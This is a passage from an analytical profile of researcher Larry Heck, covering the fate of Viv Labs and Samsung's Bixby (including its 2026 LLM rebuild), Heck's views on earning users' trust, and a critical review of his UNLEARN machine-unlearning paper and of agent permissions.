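At least seven people left Viv's Bixby team between January and April 2020. Cheyer followed that summer, as did a lead conversation designer, a senior engineer and the former head of developer relations. Bloomberg and Reuters reported at the time that Samsung might give Google Assistant more prominence, or drop Bixby from its phones, in return for a share of Google's revenue. Cheyer told VentureBeat only that he had no plans for what to do next. Founders often leave a few years after selling their company,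 so his exit alone is weak evidence of trouble.

In September, Samsung closed the separate team that recruited developers for Bixby, cutting five jobs. According to *Samsung Bixby Developer Relations Team Cuts Staff* (2020), Viv Labs kept its much larger developer support staff, but neither company was advertising any Bixby jobs.

Heck stayed until 2021. That March, Samsung merged Viv Labs into Samsung Research America, ending the independence it had promised Viv in 2016. A Samsung official said the aim was to bring the staff together and develop Bixby more efficiently, Jung reports in *Samsung Electronics Merged with VIV Labs*. Jung also reports that Heck was still working on Bixby at Samsung's American branch that June, but wrongly calls him a co-founder of Viv. Georgia Tech announced his appointment on 14 July, and he started there on 15 August.

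Samsung kept Bixby and eventually rebuilt it, releasing a test version in February 2026 and the finished version on 31 March (Samsung, 2026). Jisun Park, who heads the language AI team in Samsung's mobile business, said in an interview with Samsung (2026) that the old Bixby classified each request and carried out a preset scenario. He said the new one has a large language model at its core, which interprets the request and makes its own plan. His team turned Bixby's individual functions into components that the model can call and combine.

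This is close to what Kittlaus demonstrated in 2016, which makes Park's description of the old Bixby rather surprising. He may have been simplifying, or Samsung may have relied on preset scenarios for controlling its devices and used Viv's program generator mainly for capsules. Viv planned by linking actions whose inputs and outputs developers had formally described, whereas a language model can plan from ordinary descriptions of what each function does. The language model therefore handles unexpected wording better, but it can also choose the wrong function.

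Samsung now calls Bixby a "device agent", and most of the company's examples involve settings. If a user says the screen shouldn't turn off while they are looking at it, Bixby finds the setting that keeps it on, so the user doesn't need to know its name. For other questions, Bixby searches the web through Perplexity, an AI search company. In Samsung's example, someone asks for hotels in Seoul with swimming pools for children, and Bixby shows a list of results. At the Note 9 launch in 2018, it had filled in a restaurant booking as well.

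## What has Heck said about earning users' trust?

Heck has mostly treated trust as something an assistant earns by being useful. In interviews since 2019, he has argued that an assistant should keep a conversation going when it fails to understand, be worth using from the first day, and visibly improve with feedback. He also wants people to control their own privacy, and his lab works on removing information from trained models. He has said much less about assistants that act for their users, a subject that matters more now that personal agents can send email and make purchases.

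### "I'm still learning"

In January 2019, when Bixby still had few users, Heck told Korean reporters at a Samsung office in San Jose that, despite five to seven years of progress, "we are still very early in this space". According to SMEStreet's *Samsung to Strengthen AI Product Development*, he described his role as thinking from the perspective of users' trust, and said people want a personal assistant they can rely on to always be helpful.

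Heck objected to two stock replies, "I'm sorry I don't understand" and "I'm still learning", because they end the conversation. Someone who asks for a table on Friday and hears "I'm still learning" can't tell whether the assistant misheard, needed different wording or had no restaurant service, so it makes sense to phone the restaurant next time.

Heck called his remedy "user empowerment" and aimed for an assistant that is always helpful, always learning, always there and always safe. SMEStreet explains the term as meaning that users should influence how the AI on their devices adapts to them. The example is a device that uses movement and touch as well as voice to follow a person's needs. This doesn't fit the name very well, because a motion sensor collects more information about the user without giving the user more control over the device. A better example would be an assistant that lets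 people explain a request it doesn't recognize and then remembers the explanation.

The stock replies have become less of a problem since assistants moved to large language models, but the opposite fault is now common. The models that Laban and colleagues tested in 2025 tended to guess at missing details and carry on. An assistant that tries to always be helpful will often do this, and a confident wrong answer can damage trust more than an apology. Heck was complaining about dead ends, though, and an assistant can admit that it is unsure without creating one, for example by asking which Friday the user means.

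### Useful on the first day

After leaving Samsung in 2021, Heck told businesses that build software for understanding conversations that their product has to be useful to customers from the start, or they won't give feedback. He said developers then have to act on that feedback quickly, and that customers lose motivation if they can't see that it improved the product. Heck said he had learned this at Nuance, where the core technology team needed a direct connection to customers. He warned that the problem "is never solved".

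He also thought that developers could learn a lot from very few customers, even fewer than ten. This works best when each customer is a company with thousands of callers of its own. With nine individual users, the chance that at least one runs into a fault affecting one person in three is about 97%, but for a fault affecting one person in a hundred, it is only about 9%. In 2010, Heck and his co-authors had found that rare requests were missing from the training data, so a small group of early customers can't replace wider testing.

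By 2024 Heck was recommending "dogfooding", Silicon Valley's term for using the products you make, from the phrase "eating your own dog food". He told Georgia Tech that the way to lead in a field is to make technology that its creators want to use every day, and actually do. His lab was running its assistant, AVA, on a large screen in an open space and planned for everyone to talk to it whenever they walked past. He imagined researchers asking AVA to read papers and suggest what to study next, and students borrowing a personal version that would tutor them throughout their degree. This use would supply data and feedback.

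Daily use should expose some faults that a test of single requests would miss, such as the Google team's system losing accuracy once it had to hold its own conversations. But people who build an assistant soon learn which phrasings work, often without noticing, and they forgive mistakes they understand. Heck's father, who could not manage an airline's phone line, had none of these advantages. Dogfooding is probably better at showing whether an assistant is worth using than whether a stranger can use it.

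### When should an assistant interrupt?

Heck thought assistants should stay passive until they could judge when an interruption was appropriate. In his example, two friends are deciding where to eat and have invited an assistant to listen. One wonders aloud whether there are any good Chinese restaurants near Los Altos, and the assistant shows a map and perhaps suggests a highly rated place. The friends can ignore it and keep talking.

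This is technically difficult because people talking to each other hesitate and leave sentences unfinished, which makes both speech recognition and language understanding harder. An assistant that listens to a whole conversation also can't rely on hearing its name to detect when someone is addressing it. It has to decide for every remark whether a response would help, and it interrupts people if it responds when it shouldn't. Listening also raises privacy concerns even when the assistant stays silent. Heck's friends had invited it, but a third person who joined their table might not know that it was there.

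His advice seems at odds with his 2018 editorial for Samsung, which looked forward to connected devices that would "recommend and perform, on their own". His rainy-morning example was more cautious: the lights come on without a request, but the refrigerator needs approval before it buys anything. Heck didn't present this as a rule, but a reasonable one would be that the more harm a mistaken action would do to the user, the more clearly the user should have to ask for it.

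### A face-to-face assistant

In 2026 Heck told the Georgia Research Alliance that his goal was a digital avatar capable of full, rich conversations. It would interpret tone of voice, facial expressions and hand gestures as well as words. He named emotion, delay and the shortage of recorded face-to-face conversations as obstacles.

Emotion is hard to teach by example because there are too many combinations of situation, wording and expression to collect. Heck's lab therefore looked for signs of emotion inside existing language models. It found that the models represent emotions such as anger across many neurons in many layers, not in a single neuron. Georgia Research Alliance's *Larry Heck, Ph.D* describes a module from the lab that makes a model interpret a text as happier or sadder without changing its meaning. This work concerns text, but an avatar would also have to read faces and voices,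 and a model that recognises an angry sentence may still be wrong about whether the speaker is angry.

Responses are delayed because requests usually travel to a data centre and back. To reduce this delay, Heck proposes running more of the assistant on the user's device, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. He said these were starting to catch up with the leading companies' models on tasks such as coding. To speed them up, his lab uses speculative decoding, which guesses several words ahead and verifies the guesses, instead of producing one word at a time. The lab also prunes large models into smaller ones that can run on a wider range of devices.

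Running the model on the device also means that private conversations can stay there. This protects a diary entry more fully than a restaurant booking, because the assistant still has to send the restaurant a name and a time.

A more lifelike avatar may also win trust for the wrong reasons. In a study by Fu-Chia Yang, Siqi Guo and Christos Mousas, people talked to virtual agents, some of which looked and sounded like someone they knew. Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more* reports that participants were significantly more likely to trust the familiar agents and to consider them knowledgeable, although the information was the same. In Heck's account, people trust an assistant because it helps them. The study doesn't refute this, because it did not test how trust changes after an agent makes mistakes. But it does mean that rising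 trust is weak evidence of a better assistant, since a company could raise trust by changing the face and voice without making the answers more reliable.

### Can a model forget?

In another interview with the Georgia Research Alliance, Heck said there was no such thing as "risk-free technology that gives you everything you want". He wanted consumers to control their privacy, and companies to make that control easier so that trust could build. Some of this control is easy to provide, such as a button that deletes old recordings. Deleting something that a language model learned in training is much harder, because the information is spread through the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Retraining without the unwanted data would remove it, but Heck put the cost of building a large model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

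In *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2024) proposed a method that needs less computation and tested it on Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. To find the part of the weights that a particular skill uses, they take the same network with random weights and train it on examples of the skill, one layer at a time. They force each layer's training through a narrow bottleneck, producing a simple matrix (a grid of numbers) that captures little besides that skill. Subtracting this matrix from the original model's corresponding weights should then remove the skill.

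Related skills overlap, so plain subtraction damages them too. To prevent this, Lizzo and Heck train a second matrix on a related skill that they want to keep. They treat each matrix as a set of directions and remove from the first set whatever it shares with the second. For a direction v in the first matrix and a direction u in the second, the calculation is:

v′ = v − (v·u / u·u) u

The fraction measures how far v points along u. Subtracting that part leaves v′ at right angles to u, so removing v′ should leave the related skill alone. Lizzo and Heck don't explain why directions learned from random starting weights should line up with those in the original model, so the case for the method rests on its results:

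| Skill removed | Related skill protected? | Score on removed skill | Score on related skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths word problems | No | 0.483 → 0.017 | Arithmetic: 0.991 → 0.633 |
| School maths word problems | Yes | 0.483 → 0.087 | Arithmetic: 0.991 → 0.956 |
| Questions about stories | Yes | 0.778 → 0.135 | Questions from web searches: 0.680 → 0.628 |
| Arithmetic | Yes | 0.991 → 0.825 | School maths word problems: 0.483 → 0.461 |

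The paper's main claim is that the method can make a model forget 96% of the targeted knowledge while its other performance stays within 2.5% of the original. That result comes from the first row, without protection, and "other performance" means unrelated tasks such as judging film reviews. In the same experiment, the model's arithmetic score fell by more than a third. With protection, the arithmetic score barely changed, but the model forgot only 82% of its ability to solve word problems. For similar skills in general, Lizzo and Heck claim that the model forgets nearly 80% of the targeted skill while the related skill stays within 10% of its original level.

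That is still clearly better than the three older methods. When those methods removed questions about stories, the score on web-search questions fell to between 0.229 and 0.415, compared with 0.628 for the new method. The new method failed in the last row of the table because word problems rely on arithmetic, so protecting one also protected most of the other.

The larger limitation for privacy is that these experiments removed whole skills, while a user may want a model to forget something much narrower, such as a home address. Lizzo and Heck left the removal of specific facts to future work. Heck said in 2026 that the lab had since published more papers and received a patent, but the Georgia Research Alliance still describes the work as in early development.

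A low score also doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge, because another prompt or a little more training might bring it back. Lizzo and Heck did not test for this. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers and regard attempts to extract the supposedly forgotten content as a critical test of any unlearning method. They also note that the field has no strict and consistent definition of unlearning.

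The verifiable guarantees they describe come from methods that prepare for deletion during training. The developer divides the data into parts and saves copies of the model along the way. When someone asks for a deletion, training restarts from a copy that wasn't trained on that data. Qiu and colleagues note that this can't help with a model that is already trained, which is the case Heck's method was meant for. Someone with a legal right to deletion would presumably want the guarantee, which a 96% lower score on a test doesn't provide.

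### Assistants that act for people

Heck often compares a good assistant to Iron Man's suit, which gives its wearer extraordinary powers. He told the Georgia Research Alliance that the suit "can't do anything by itself", and he expects people to share more information with technology that extends them in this way. A suit that can't act alone leaves its wearer in charge. But AI-CARING's *Larry Heck* gives his lab's long-term goal as "an autonomous digital human". That autonomy is in conversation, which an avatar can have without access to anyone's bank account. A personal agent that answers email while its owner is asleep both converses and acts on its own, so the comparison with the suit no longer fits.

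Such an agent needs permission, and it isn't obvious how much a user has given. In 2019 Bixby offered to remember whether someone preferred Uber or Lyft. Remembering that preference doesn't authorise Bixby to order a car whenever the calendar shows a meeting across town. Asking before every step would be tiresome, but an agent that asks only once may act years later on a permission its user has forgotten. Heck's principle that consumers should control privacy covers what an assistant may know. It would need to extend to what an assistant may do, with limits, for example, on how much it can spend or whom it can write to.

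Mistakes are a harder problem for Heck's account, because the feedback loop assumes that users will tolerate some. This is reasonable when an assistant misunderstands a question and does better the next day. But if it sends a confidential email to the wrong client, the improvement comes too late for that user. The new Bixby's errors are often easy to reverse, such as a wrongly changed screen setting. But payments and messages need a check before the agent acts, or a delay during which the user can cancel.

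Someone also has to bear the loss when these precautions fail. Samsung's TM Roh (2026) wrote in *AI Doesn’t Need to Outthink You. It Needs to Understand You* that AI "no longer merely answers". A wrong answer often costs the user nothing, but if an agent orders ten tickets instead of one, someone has to pay for the other nine. The fault could lie with the user's vague request, the company that made the agent, or the ticket seller's software.

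Heck did not discuss permission to act, reversing mistakes or responsibility for them in his 2026 interview with the Georgia Research Alliance. He said unlearning could reduce harmful and biased answers, but he did not mention wider risks from AI. He didn't mention those risks in 2024 either, when he told Georgia Tech that he saw AI as a collaborator that "augments and elevates humanity" rather than displacing people. Both were short interviews about his career and his lab, so the omissions don't show what he thinks about these subjects.
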